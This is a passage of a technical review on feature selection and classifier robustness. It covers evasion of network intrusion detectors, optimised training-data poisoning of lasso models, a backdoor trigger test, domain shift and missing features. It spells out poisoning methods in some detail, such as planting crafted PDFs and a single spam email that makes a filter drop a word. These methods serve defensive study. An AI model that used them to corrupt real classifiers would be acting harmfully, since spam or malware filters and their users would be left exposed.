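Keeping the features arithmetically consistent mattered less. Depending on the attack, 74% to 93% of Zaro's altered flows broke arithmetic rules, such as bytes per second equaling total bytes divided by duration. Recalculating those features after each step made no significant difference to how many flows the detectors caught in the strongest test. Zaro enforced only eight such rules and didn't vary the number of features, so the result doesn't show whether feature-space tests make detectors with many features look weaker than they are.

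### Tests that start from packets

A more realistic test would alter the packets themselves. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises four requirements from earlier work by Pierazzi and colleagues. The attacker must be able to make the changes, the traffic must still function as intended, the changes must survive preprocessing, and the result must look plausible.

Attacks sometimes fail for these reasons. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports that altered traffic became less effective once the researchers saved it as packet files and read it back in. But realistic attacks can also work very well. The attack in *PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which builds malicious traffic packet by packet, evaded detection about 93% of the time on average.

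To measure the effect of feature count, researchers would need to let an attacker make the same packet changes against detectors with 12, 30 and 123 features. After each change, they would extract the features again and check that the attack still worked. Measuring the attacker's effort in added bytes or seconds of delay would also avoid the problem with ε, because neither unit depends on the number of features.

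The perturb-ability paper comes fairly close to such a test. In it, elShehaby and Matrawy scored each feature by how easily an outsider could change it without breaking the connection or the attack, and classed 31 of the 88 features in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 as easy to change. They then trained four detectors on a separate collection of real packet captures and padded the malicious packets with random bytes. When the detectors used all features, the padded packets evaded an SVM in up to 39% of attempts and a convolutional network in up to 38%, but never evaded a simpler neural network or a random forest.

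After the researchers retrained the detectors on only the features that are hardest to change, the padding never succeeded against any of them, and they performed about as well as before on unaltered traffic. Padding mostly alters features that the retrained detectors no longer use, which makes the perfect score less surprising. The result supports dropping features that an intruder can easily change, but it can't show whether having fewer features helped in itself, because the experiment didn't include a detector with equally few features chosen in the usual way.

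## Corrupted training data and the choice of features

Some attackers can alter the training data as well as the inputs to a finished classifier. Mail providers retrain their filters on messages that users label, so a spammer with an ordinary account can supply examples. Researchers collect malware with honeypots, which are machines they deliberately leave open to infection, and an attacker can send files there too.

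Examples planted in the training data can change a classifier's weights. They can also change which features it uses if the designer chose the features from that data rather than fixing them in advance. Xiao and colleagues describe two ways to exploit this. A spammer might keep a filter from selecting certain words, so that later messages containing them get through while the filter seems to work normally. Or an attacker might push the selection towards whichever features cause the most mistakes, to make the system useless. Their experiments test only the second attack, against the lasso, ridge regression and the elastic net.

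### Finding the most damaging file

Suppose the attacker plants one file with feature values $x_c$ and a fixed label. The designer trains a linear classifier $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$ on all the data, including the planted file. The attacker wants that classifier to do as badly as possible on clean data:

$$\max_{x_c}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\tfrac12\big(f(\hat x_j)-\hat y_j\big)^2+\lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

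Here $\hat x_j$ and $\hat y_j$ are the features and labels of $m$ clean examples that the attacker holds, $\Omega$ is the designer's penalty and $\lambda$ is its strength. The designer minimises the same kind of quantity over data that includes the planted file. That file affects the attacker's formula only through $w$ and $b$, so the attacker must solve the designer's training problem before evaluating a candidate file.

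To improve the file step by step, the attacker needs to know how $w$ and $b$ would respond to a small change in it. Retraining for every possible change would take too long. Xiao and colleagues instead use the fact that the slope of the designer's objective is zero at the end of training. If it stays zero as the planted file changes slightly, the response must satisfy a set of linear equations:

$$\begin{bmatrix}\Sigma+\lambda v&\mu\\ \mu^\top&1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\partial w/\partial x_c\\ \partial b/\partial x_c\end{bmatrix}=-\frac1n\begin{bmatrix}M\\ w^\top\end{bmatrix}$$

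$\Sigma$ holds the average products of pairs of features, $\mu$ holds the features' averages, and $n$ is the number of training examples. $M$ depends on the planted file, the weights and the classifier's error on that file. $v$ is zero for the lasso and the identity matrix for ridge regression.

The attacker solves these equations to find which way to change the file's feature values. The algorithm takes a step in that direction, moves any out-of-range value back into the allowed range, and retrains the model. If there are several planted files, the algorithm adjusts them one at a time and repeats the cycle until the damage stops growing.

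The equations also suggest why ridge regression might hold up better. If two features nearly duplicate each other, their rows in $\Sigma$ are nearly equal, and a tiny change to the planted file can move a lot of weight from one feature to the other. Ridge regression limits this movement by adding $\lambda$ along the diagonal of $\Sigma$, which the lasso does not do.

### Fifteen files among three hundred

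The experiments used 5,993 malicious PDF files and 5,951 harmless ones, with the counts of 114 keywords as features. Xiao and colleagues capped each count at 20 because an attacker could otherwise sway the training at will by repeating a keyword. They trained on 300 files, tested on 5,000 and averaged the results over five random splits.

Without poisoning, the lasso mislabelled about 2% of the test files, or roughly 100. When planted files made up 20% of the training data (75 files added to the original 300), it mislabelled about 20% of the test files, or roughly 1,000. The error rose slightly less for ridge regression and the elastic net. Copying random training files and flipping their labels did much less damage than the optimised attack.

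To see how poisoning affected the choice of features, the researchers used Kuncheva's consistency index. For two sets that each contain $k$ of the $d$ available features and have $r$ in common, it is

$$I=\frac{rd-k^2}{k(d-k)}$$

The index is 1 for identical sets and about 0 for sets that overlap only as much as expected by chance. For example, two random sets of 30 keywords out of 114 share about eight. If they shared 19, the index would be 0.5.

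Correcting for chance matters because larger sets overlap more by chance. *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) reports both Kuncheva's index and the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either set. Two random sets of 30 keywords would have a Jaccard index of about 0.15, and two random sets of 50 would have one of about 0.28.

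Xiao and colleagues compared the 30 and the 50 features with the largest weights before and after poisoning. For the lasso and the elastic net, the index quickly fell to about zero. Less than 5% poison (at most 15 planted files) made the lasso's choice of features almost random. Ridge regression held up better. The researchers suggest this is because it uses more features and spreads weight more evenly, so each training example has less influence.

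They conclude that an attacker can "almost arbitrarily control feature selection", which goes further than their results. An index of zero means the attacker scrambled the selection, but steering it towards particular keywords might be much harder. The attacker's formula contains only the error and the penalty, so this attack didn't aim at a particular set. The lasso's selection also broke down with much less poisoning than it took to produce 20% error, so some of the change may have been harmless swaps between nearly interchangeable keywords.

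### Near-duplicates trade places

Swaps like these also happen without an attacker. *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* (Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, 2018) calls a selection algorithm unstable if a small change in the data leads to large changes in the chosen features. This is likely when features are correlated, because there is little basis for choosing one over another.

Take 100 spam emails, labelled 1, and some legitimate emails, labelled 0. Ninety-nine of the spam emails contain both "money" and "cash", one contains only one of the two words, and the legitimate emails contain neither. The classifier has no constant term, and training minimises half the sum of squared errors plus ten times the penalty. The weights are:

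| Word in the odd email | Lasso: "money" | Lasso: "cash" | Ridge: "money" | Ridge: "cash" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "money" | 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| "cash" | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Changing one word in one training email makes the lasso replace the feature it had selected with the one it had dropped. Ridge regression's weights barely change. An email containing both words gets the same score from either version of the lasso classifier, so the designer might not notice any difference in accuracy.

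A spammer could exploit this. Suppose the first 99 spam emails are already in the training data and the spammer wants to use "money" in future emails. Planting one spam email that mentions only "cash" is enough to make the lasso drop "money". The spammer can then write "money" instead of "cash", similar to the substitutions spammers use to evade a finished filter. The planted email is correctly labeled as spam, so checking labels wouldn't expose it.

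Designers can look for this kind of instability by repeating the selection on resampled data, but they also need a way to score how well the selections agree. *Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results* (2020) counts at least 16 proposed measures. Kuncheva's index treats replacing "money" with "cash" the same as replacing it with an unrelated word, so it can understate how stable a selection is in practice. *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations* (Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues, 2019) addresses how to measure stability when features are correlated.

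### Why a sparse algorithm can't be stable

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, proved that the lasso is unstable in a different sense, which concerns its predictions and not its choice of features. Train an algorithm on $m$ examples, then remove one and train again. The algorithm has a uniform stability bound of $\beta_m$ if

$$\big|\ell(L_S,s)-\ell(L_{S\setminus i},s)\big|\le\beta_m$$

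for every training set $S$, every removed example $i$ and every test example $s$. $L_S$ is the model trained on $S$, $L_{S\setminus i}$ is the model trained without example $i$, and $\ell$ is the error. For ridge regression, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, so a single example matters less and less as the training set grows. For the lasso, the bound need not shrink at all.

The proof relies on duplicated features, an idea we can illustrate with two words. Suppose 99 spam emails contain both "money" and "cash", and one legitimate email contains only "cash". With the same penalty as before, the lasso puts all its weight on "money" and correctly gives the legitimate email a score of 0. Without that email, the two words are interchangeable in the training data, so putting all the weight on "cash" is as good a solution as any. If the lasso chose that solution, the legitimate email would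 score about 0.9. Adding more spam with both words wouldn't reduce this jump.

In the full theorem, removing one example can change the lasso's error by as much as the worst error it could make with half as many features, where that worst case is taken over all allowed training sets and test examples labelled zero. *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012) extended the conclusion to sparse algorithms in general.

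This is a worst-case result. The proof relies on exact duplicates and, where several solutions are equally good, uses the least favourable one. It doesn't show that a typical lasso classifier's predictions change much when one training example is removed. The 2008 paper also proves that the lasso, like the penalties for SVMs, guards against a limited amount of noise in the features. The lasso can therefore cope well with noisy measurements and still be highly sensitive to a single training example.

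### Stronger penalties and smaller models

Xiao and colleagues kept the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, fixed however much poison they added. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, argue that this makes the classifiers look more vulnerable than they are, because the best strength changes under attack. In their version, the designer tunes $\lambda$ on a small set of trusted examples. The attacker knows this set and chooses the poison accordingly.

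As the attacker planted more examples, the tuned $\lambda$ rose, and both L1 and L2 penalties reduced the damage. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also report that regularisation made embedded feature selection more stable. A larger $\lambda$ usually makes the lasso keep fewer features, so a designer who raises it in response to poisoning might end up with a smaller set, whereas Xiao and colleagues favour larger ones.

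The defence depends on having trusted examples. Ordinary cross-validation wouldn't work as well, because the planted examples would end up in the validation data too. A designer who has trusted examples could also use them to choose the features.

Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, makes a more direct case for small models. When a linear model has many features, each honest example pulls the weights in a nearly random direction, while a poisoner can make every planted example pull the same way. With $D$ features, one planted example can have roughly the influence of $\sqrt D$ honest ones. Hoang proved that poisoners can make training come to rest at any weights they like, with high probability, if

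$$D\ \ge\ 169\,\frac{H^2}{P^2}$$

where $H$ is the number of honest examples and $P$ the number of planted ones. This holds even when the designer uses either of two standard defences that limit the pull of each example. The proof also requires a very large honest dataset whose features have no preferred direction.

With 100 clean examples for every planted one, the threshold is about 1.7 million features. In the PDF experiment at 20% poison, the threshold would be about 2,700. That is far more than the 114 keywords, so the theorem doesn't explain the damage there.

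Hoang's simulations are closer to ordinary feature selection. With 5,000 honest examples, adding features first reduced the error under poisoning and then increased it. The best number of features fell as the amount of poison grew. But the simulated features were already sorted by their true importance, so the poisoner could affect only the weights. The simulations are therefore a good argument for using fewer features when the designer can rank them on trusted data or from knowledge of the subject, but a weaker one for letting the lasso choose them from data that may be poisoned.

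### Four reduction methods and five classifiers

Meymani and Razavi-Far tested whether common reduction methods help against poisoning and the uniform shift they applied at test time. Their dataset has 16 classes and more than 11,000 samples. Besides recursive feature elimination and PCA, they used permutation importance and mutual information. Permutation importance shuffles each feature's values in turn and measures how much performance drops, while mutual information scores how much each feature alone reveals about the class.

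One attack flipped the labels of 5% or 15% of the training examples, chosen from those near an SVM's boundary. Another planted a backdoor, which teaches a classifier to give a label of the attacker's choice whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For these poisoning attacks, the effects on lost accuracy were:

| Classifier | Permutation importance | Mutual information | Recursive elimination | PCA |
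|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Less lost, largest effect | Less lost | Slightly less lost | Slightly less lost |
| Decision tree | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Random forest | Less lost | More lost | Mostly more lost | Almost no effect |
| Neural network | Less lost | Less lost | Less lost | Less lost |
| K-nearest neighbours | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |

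(K-nearest neighbours labels an input by a vote among the most similar training examples.) Across all the attacks, including the uniform shift, permutation importance and mutual information reduced the damage most consistently. Recursive elimination and PCA were less consistent.

These results seem to contradict those of Xiao and colleagues, but the experiments differ in important ways. Meymani and Razavi-Far didn't test the lasso or report how poisoning changed the selected features. Their attack flipped labels without changing the features, while Xiao and colleagues optimised the features of every planted file. Hoang argues that label flipping is a poor test in high dimensions, because it does about $\sqrt D$ times less harm than an attack that also controls the features. Some of the effects in the table may be small because there was little damage to reduce.

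### A score that can reward lost accuracy

Meymani and Razavi-Far measure the benefit of each method with what they call a mitigation score:

$$\text{score}=(C_{\text{before}}-A_{\text{before}})-(C_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{after}})$$

$C$ is performance without an attack, $A$ is performance under attack, and "before" and "after" refer to the feature reduction. A positive score means that the attack lowers the reduced model's performance less than the full model's.

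Suppose an attack lowers the full model's accuracy from 0.95 to 0.60 and the reduced model's from 0.70 to 0.50. The full model loses 0.35 and the reduced model loses 0.20, so the score is +0.15, even though the reduced model is less accurate both with and without the attack.

Rearranging the formula shows why this happens:

$$\text{score}=(A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}})+(C_{\text{before}}-C_{\text{after}})$$

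The score adds the accuracy the model loses on clean data to the accuracy it gains under attack. In the example, accuracy under attack falls by 0.10 and clean accuracy falls by 0.25, so the score is +0.15. A classifier that always gave the same label would lose no accuracy to a test-time attack, so it would score +0.35.

Negative scores can also be misleading. If feature reduction raises clean accuracy by five percentage points and accuracy under attack by two, the score is −0.03, even though both improved.

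The paper's plots show mitigation scores for accuracy and macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over classes), but not the performance figures used to calculate them. Readers therefore can't tell whether a positive score comes from better performance under attack or worse performance on clean data. Meymani and Razavi-Far acknowledge that the score measures relative improvement, not absolute performance. They also tuned the reduction methods by cross-validation, which makes a drop as large as the one in the example less likely. If the paper reported each model's clean accuracy before and after reduction, readers could subtract the loss in clean accuracy from the accuracy score to get the change in accuracy under attack.

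### A trigger in every other feature

The backdoor test has another problem. Its trigger adds 0.01 to every odd-numbered feature. The attacker puts the trigger in 20% of the training examples and relabels them as the target class, then adds the trigger to every test example.

The dataset has roughly 260 features, and the trigger changes about 130 of them, for a total change of about 1.3. If the designer keeps 40 features and half of them are odd-numbered, the total change falls to 0.2. Feature selection can therefore weaken the trigger even if it picks features at random. The size of this effect depends partly on the order of the dataset's columns, which is unrelated to how useful the features are. If the designer dropped every odd-numbered feature, the trigger would disappear, leaving only the wrong labels in the training data.

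Feature selection could also help the attacker. In the poisoned data, the trigger predicts the target class, so a method that scores features on those data may favour features that contain the trigger. A trigger that adds 0.01 to a feature is hard to notice if the feature varies continuously, but easy to detect if the feature normally takes only the values 0 and 1, because a value of 1.01 would not otherwise occur. With PCA, the trigger can still affect the components that are kept.

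Meymani and Razavi-Far assume an attacker with perfect knowledge of the data and the model. Such an attacker would place the trigger in features the designer will keep. A fairer test would also place the trigger in kept features, alter the same number of features in the full and reduced models, and count how often the trigger produces the target label.

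## New populations and missing features in tabular data

Classifiers can also fail without an attack, such as when a hospital uses a model on patients unlike those in the training data or when a sensor breaks. Extra features can help or hurt in these cases, as a simple vote shows.

Suppose each feature votes for one of two classes and is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and the classifier goes with the majority. One designer uses nine features, and another keeps only three of them. Their classifiers are right this often:

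| What changes | Three features | Nine features |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.4% | 90.1% |
| One feature in use becomes a coin flip | 70.0% | 87.4% |
| Three of the six extra features become coin flips | 78.4% | 80.4% |
| Four of the six extra features become coin flips | 78.4% | 76.1% |
| All six extra features become coin flips | 78.4% | 66.3% |
| All six extra features become wrong 70% of the time | 78.4% | 32.5% |

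When a single feature fails, redundancy helps, and the large classifier loses 2.7 points while the small one loses 8.4. But if the failures are concentrated among the features that the second designer dropped, selection helps, and the small classifier performs better once four of the six have failed. If the extra features reverse instead of becoming useless, the large classifier performs worse than the small one after two reversals.

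A feature can make a classifier more robust without making it more accurate. Suppose the six extra features are exact copies of the first three, so that every vote counts three times. The nine-feature classifier is then right 78.4% of the time, the same as the three-feature one, and a designer who selects for accuracy would drop the copies. But if one feature in each classifier becomes a coin flip, the three-feature classifier falls to 70.0%, while the nine-feature classifier stays at 78.4% because the two intact copies outvote the broken one.

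### The case for keeping only stable features

Feature selection protects the classifier only if the designer can tell in advance which features will fail. One popular approach is to look at which features cause the outcome. Smoking helps cause lung disease, and a cough is a symptom of it. Both predict the disease, but a cough predicts it less well during a flu outbreak, while smoking does about as much damage as before.

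More generally, a designer can look for a subset of features $S$ that has the same relationship to the label $Y$ in every domain, meaning every population or setting where the model might run:

$$P^{i}(Y\mid X_S)=P^{j}(Y\mid X_S)\quad\text{for all domains } i \text{ and } j$$

Researchers call such a subset invariant. The survey *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024) recommends this approach because causal features tend to remain stable across domains.

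*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes a theoretical guarantee for causal features, then tests whether it matters in practice. Suppose the features include every direct cause of the label, and domains differ only because of changes to the features, not to the process that produces the label. Then a model built on the direct causes has the lowest possible worst-case error. But the worst case covers arbitrarily large changes, and a model prepared for those may do poorly when the change is small.

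*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows how large the change has to be. A linear model predicts an outcome from two causes and two symptoms. The outcome is the sum of the causes plus noise, and each symptom is the outcome plus noise. Each noise term has a variance of 1. In the new population, both causes are higher by $t$, which raises the outcome and therefore both symptoms. One symptom also rises by a further $t$, while the other still equals the outcome plus noise.

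The full model averages three equally reliable readings of the outcome (the sum of the causes and each of the two symptoms), so its expected squared error is 1/3 in the original population. In the new population, the higher causes add no error because the outcome rises with them. But the drifting symptom now reads $t$ too high, which makes the average $t/3$ too high and adds $t^2/9$ to the expected squared error.

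| Features used | $t=0$ | $t=1$ | $t=2$ | $t=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both causes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One cause | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 11.00 |

Dropping the drifting symptom helps only if $t$ is above about 1.2, which is more than a standard deviation of the noise. Keeping only the causes helps only if $t$ is above about 2.4, and even then it is worse than also keeping the stable symptom. Selecting causal features therefore gives a different set from selecting invariant ones, and a designer who drops every symptom loses useful information.

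The bottom row shows that a model that uses only some of the causes can do worse than the full model. If the model ignores the second cause, it misses that cause's rise by $t$, and its error of $2+t^2$ is higher than the full model's for every $t$. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) can produce such a model. It tests which subsets of features look stable across several training domains and keeps only the features that all of those subsets share. In the example, if the training domains differ only in the first cause, ICP keeps only that cause.

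### Sixteen tasks and no win for causal features

Nastl and Hardt tested causal selection on 16 classification tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset divided naturally into domains. For predicting high income, for instance, they trained models on data from other parts of the United States and tested them on data from New England. For predicting unemployment, they tested models on people without a high school diploma.

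They sorted the features by hand, using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They counted a feature as causal if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects the feature. A wider "arguably causal" set added features that plausibly affect the label and features that may both affect it and be affected by it. For diabetes, the causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure was anti-causal, meaning that diabetes helps cause it.

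The causal sets were often very small:

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hospital readmission | 46 | 42 | 5 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Childhood lead exposure | 7 | 6 | 5 |

For each feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model, including boosted trees and neural networks, and chose settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. The main comparison used about 42,000 trained models.

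In all 16 tasks, models with all features had the highest accuracy both inside and outside the training domains, allowing for statistical error. The arguably causal sets also did better than the causal sets in all 16. Five tasks had anti-causal features, and adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain every time, even though they predicted almost nothing by themselves and did extremely badly in the new domain in two of the five.

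Nastl and Hardt also measured the shift gap, the accuracy a model loses when it moves to the new domain. This is closer to what people mean by fragility, since a model can be less accurate everywhere without being more fragile. The full models had a significantly smaller gap than the causal models in seven tasks, but their gap was indistinguishable from that of the arguably causal models in 15 of 16 tasks. So moderate selection generally lowered accuracy without making the models noticeably more sensitive to the change of domain, while very heavy selection sometimes lowered accuracy and made them more sensitive.

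The gap for the causal models is hard to interpret, though. In seven tasks, these models mostly predicted the more common label. A model that always predicts that label loses accuracy in a new domain only if the label is rarer there, and gains accuracy if it is more common, whichever features the model uses. This explains why the causal features had a clearly better gap than the full set in only one task, hospital mortality.

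The most useful check for the broader question about feature selection may be one that ignores causes. In each of 14 tasks, Nastl and Hardt drew 500 random subsets of the features and looked for any that beat the full set in the new domain. None did so significantly, except for a few in a task about whether students answer questions correctly. Those subsets all left out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding, even though it is a very clear cause of the answer. The researchers couldn't explain why dropping it helped.

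Random subsets may miss a good combination that a careful designer would find. But if the full models relied heavily on a few features that failed in the new domain, many random subsets would have left those features out and done better.

Automated methods did no better than sorting features by hand. ICP found causes in only one of the six tasks where the researchers applied it. The PC algorithm, which infers causes from patterns of statistical independence, listed the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment. Five training methods designed to find stable relationships, including invariant risk minimisation, never improved on ordinary models trained with the arguably causal features.

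### Were the shifts too mild?

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) argue that these results don't count against causal theory, because the datasets don't meet its assumptions. They looked at three tasks where the causal and full models differed especially widely: income, public health coverage and voting. Many of the features labelled causal or arguably causal showed the largest concept shift, meaning their relationship to the label changed most between domains. In the income data, these included race and place of birth. Many non-causal features barely shifted, so it is unsurprising that the models that kept them did better.

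Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels were wrong or the data left out something important. The second explanation seems quite likely. In theory, the complete set of direct causes has a stable relationship to the label, but this isn't guaranteed for each cause separately. In the example from Kostin and colleagues, the first cause looks unstable alone because the second cause has also changed. Race could likewise be a cause of income and still look unstable if another cause is missing from the data.

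They also ran a small simulation to show when causal selection does work. The outcome is

$$y=ax+s\,b\cdot r+\text{noise}$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $r$ holds the others, $a$ and $b$ are fixed, and $s$ controls how strongly the others are linked to the outcome. During training, $s$ is 1. With $s$ still at 1 in the test data, the full model wins. With $s$ at −1, so that every one of these links has reversed, the model that uses only $x$ wins.

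The formula also applies to shifts less extreme than a complete reversal. Suppose the features are independent and average zero. The full model predicts a contribution of $b\cdot r$, but the actual contribution after the shift is $s\,b\cdot r$, so the shift adds an error proportional to $(s-1)^2$. The causal model predicts no contribution from these features, so its added error is proportional to $s^2$. The two errors are equal when $s$ is one half. Dropping these features is therefore better only if their link to the outcome is likely to lose more than half its strength. If the link weakens by a third, for example, keeping them is better even though they are unstable.

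Nastl and Hardt had already accepted much of this. They wrote that their results don't contradict the theory, and in their own simulations causal features performed better only after a strong shift. They object that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in ordinary tabular data about people. They also tested whether mislabelling a single feature could have changed the result, and found that it couldn't, except in the unusual case of the students' skills. That check doesn't cover the situation Machlanski and colleagues describe, in which several labels are doubtful.

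The objection is a better defense of the theory than of the advice people draw from it. A designer who picks causal features by hand will also have doubtful labels and missing causes, and usually won't know how large the next shift will be. Nastl and Hardt suggest that advocates of causal methods should produce real datasets on which those methods work. They point to a few candidates, such as predicting deaths across a change in a hospital's record system.

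Kostin and colleagues assume that the designer has a few labelled examples from the new population, and use these to choose among models trained on different feature subsets, always including the full model. They proved that roughly $\log M/\Delta$ examples are enough to choose among $M$ models, where $\Delta$ is the difference in error between the best model and the others. The result holds when there is plenty of original training data and the number of new examples exceeds a minimum that grows with the number of features. With fewer than about $1/\Delta$ new examples, no method can reliably match the better of two models.

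Choosing between models is therefore easiest after a large shift, because unstable models then perform obviously badly. In simulations of the four-feature example, the procedure fell back on the full model after a small shift and switched to the stable subset after a large one. After intermediate shifts, four labelled examples weren't enough to choose reliably, and eight worked much better. Even a few labels can be useful to a designer, because models that are hard to tell apart perform similarly, and picking the wrong one makes little difference.

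### Two methods that select for stability

Two 2026 papers try to build stability into the selection itself. The first, Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection*, scores each subset $s$ by how well it predicts and how much its performance varies between training environments:

$$U(s)=\bar\ell(s)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(\ell_e(s)\big)$$

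Here $\ell_e(s)$ is the error in environment $e$, $\bar\ell(s)$ is the average over environments, and lower scores are better. There are too many subsets to score them all, so the method collects several hundred plausible ones from simpler selection methods and uses them to train a diffusion model, the kind that generates images by gradually removing noise. It then samples new subsets, guided by this model and the score, and keeps the features that appear in them most often. The method uses ICP at the start to decide which features to favour, but the final selection can differ if the score favours other features.

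The researchers compared this with seven other ways of selecting the same number of features on 12 datasets. They created the environments themselves, either by splitting the data on some attribute or by transforming groups of features. The new method came first on all 12, and ICP came second on all 12. For classification, the macro-F1 scores were:

| Dataset | Features available | ICP | New method | Margin |
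|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 24 | 0.712 | 0.725 | 0.013 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 0.848 | 0.985 | 0.137 |
| Pima diabetes | 9 | 0.680 | 0.712 | 0.032 |
| Spambase | 58 | 0.902 | 0.915 | 0.013 |
| UCI credit card | 25 | 0.748 | 0.762 | 0.014 |
| Human activity | 561 | 0.835 | 0.984 | 0.149 |

On the six regression datasets, its mean squared error was 6% to 8% lower than ICP's.

Most of these gains are modest, and the two large ones are a little suspicious. On the ionosphere and activity data, the other seven methods scored within 0.04 of one another, while the new method scored about 0.14 higher with the same simple classifier. The paper's figures are also sometimes inconsistent. The full method scores 0.762 on the credit card data in the main comparison but 0.725 in the test that removes its components one at a time.

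The evidence for greater stability is weaker than the evidence for better average performance. The paper compares the methods' spread between environments on four datasets, and the new method had the smallest spread on only one, the activity data. According to the text, it also had the smallest spread on OpenML-637, a regression dataset, but the paper's table lists 2.08 for the new method and 2.06 for ICP.

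Malarkkan and colleagues never report a model with all the features, which is the main gap in their evidence on whether keeping fewer features makes a model fragile. Their results suggest that some small feature sets handle shift better than others, but can't show that any of them handles it better than the full set. Causal selection lost that comparison in all 16 of Nastl and Hardt's tasks.

The second method is motivated by hardware design, where a manufacturer has to decide which sensors to build into a product before knowing where customers will use it. Each customer then trains a lasso model on local conditions, using whichever built-in sensors are helpful. A sensor that is useless in the manufacturer's data might be important for some customers, who can't add it later.

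Hanada, Akahane and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Distributionally Robust Feature Selection under Covariate Shift*, represent each customer's conditions by reweighting the manufacturer's $n$ training examples:

$$1-\delta\le w_i\le 1+\delta,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i=n$$

With $\delta=0.2$, for example, the weight of each situation in the data may be up to 20% higher or lower than it was during development. The manufacturer needs every sensor that the lasso would choose under at least one permitted set of weights. Training a model for each set is impossible because there are infinitely many sets.

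The solution uses the lasso's rule for dropping features. With reweighted examples, feature $j$ gets a weight of exactly zero whenever

$$\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\alpha_i\,x_{ij}\Big|<\lambda$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the feature's value in example $i$, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, and $\alpha_i$ measures how hard that example pulls on the finished model. The method computes an upper limit on the left-hand side that holds for every permitted set of weights. If even this limit is below $\lambda$, no customer's lasso would choose the sensor, and the manufacturer can safely leave it out.

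The method is guaranteed never to drop a sensor that some customer's lasso would choose, but it may keep sensors that no customer needs. Keeping every sensor would satisfy the same guarantee, so the method is useful only to the extent that it drops some. It can generally drop fewer as $\delta$ grows.

The guarantee also assumes covariate shift, meaning that situations become more or less common while the relationship between the features and the label stays the same. It therefore doesn't cover the drifting symptom in the example from Kostin and colleagues. It also doesn't cover situations that never occur in the manufacturer's data, since reweighting can't create new examples.

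Hanada and colleagues' setup gives a clear reason not to select features for one population alone. The lasso can choose different features when the data change, even when nobody has tampered with the data, so a set that has to serve many populations must usually be larger than the best set for any one of them. Hanada and colleagues don't claim that a larger set makes any single model more accurate under shift.

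### When features disappear

A feature can also go missing. In the voting example, if the classifier replaces a missing feature with a random guess, the effect is the same as if that feature had become a coin flip.

One failure affected the nine-feature vote much less than the three-feature vote, but the nine-feature vote has three times as many features that could fail. If each feature fails independently with a probability of 20%, the nine-feature vote falls from 90.1% to 84.5% and the three-feature vote from 78.4% to 73.2%. The larger classifier is still far more accurate, but both lose a little over five points, so it isn't noticeably less sensitive to failure. Whether extra features reduce fragility therefore depends on whether one fixes the number of failures or the chance that each feature fails.

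Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, fixed the number and planned for the worst case. They trained linear classifiers on the assumption that, for each example, an adversary deletes whichever $K$ features would do the most damage. Deleting a feature sets it to zero, which removes its contribution to the score. If $y_i$ is 1 or −1, the loss on example $i$ becomes

$$\max\Big(0,\ 1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i+\text{the sum of the } K \text{ largest values of } y_i w_j x_{ij}\Big)$$

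The last term is the support the correct answer loses. Globerson and Roweis showed that a designer can find the best weights by quadratic programming, a standard and fairly efficient kind of optimisation, without trying every possible set of deletions. They applied the method to spam filtering and handwritten digits.

This loss penalises a classifier for relying heavily on a few features, as the lasso classifier does when it puts all the weight on "money" and drops "cash". Deleting five features from the linear classifier with 100 equally useful features removes 5% of a typical malicious input's score, while deleting five from a version that keeps only ten removes half. The model therefore supports keeping redundant features, but only if deletion is the main danger, because a feature that remains but has become misleading can do more harm than a missing one.

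The more recent *TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) is a set of tests for how models handle missing features in tabular data. It covers 12 datasets, four each for choosing between two classes, choosing among several, and predicting a number. The researchers trained each model on all the features, then removed some from the test data: a single feature, the features most correlated with the label, the least correlated ones, or a random selection. They filled each gap with the feature's training average, or with its most common training value if the feature was a category.

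On the two-class tasks, accuracy fell by these amounts on average:

| Model | 20% of features missing | 40% missing | 80% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 6.5% | 19.2% | 31.0% |
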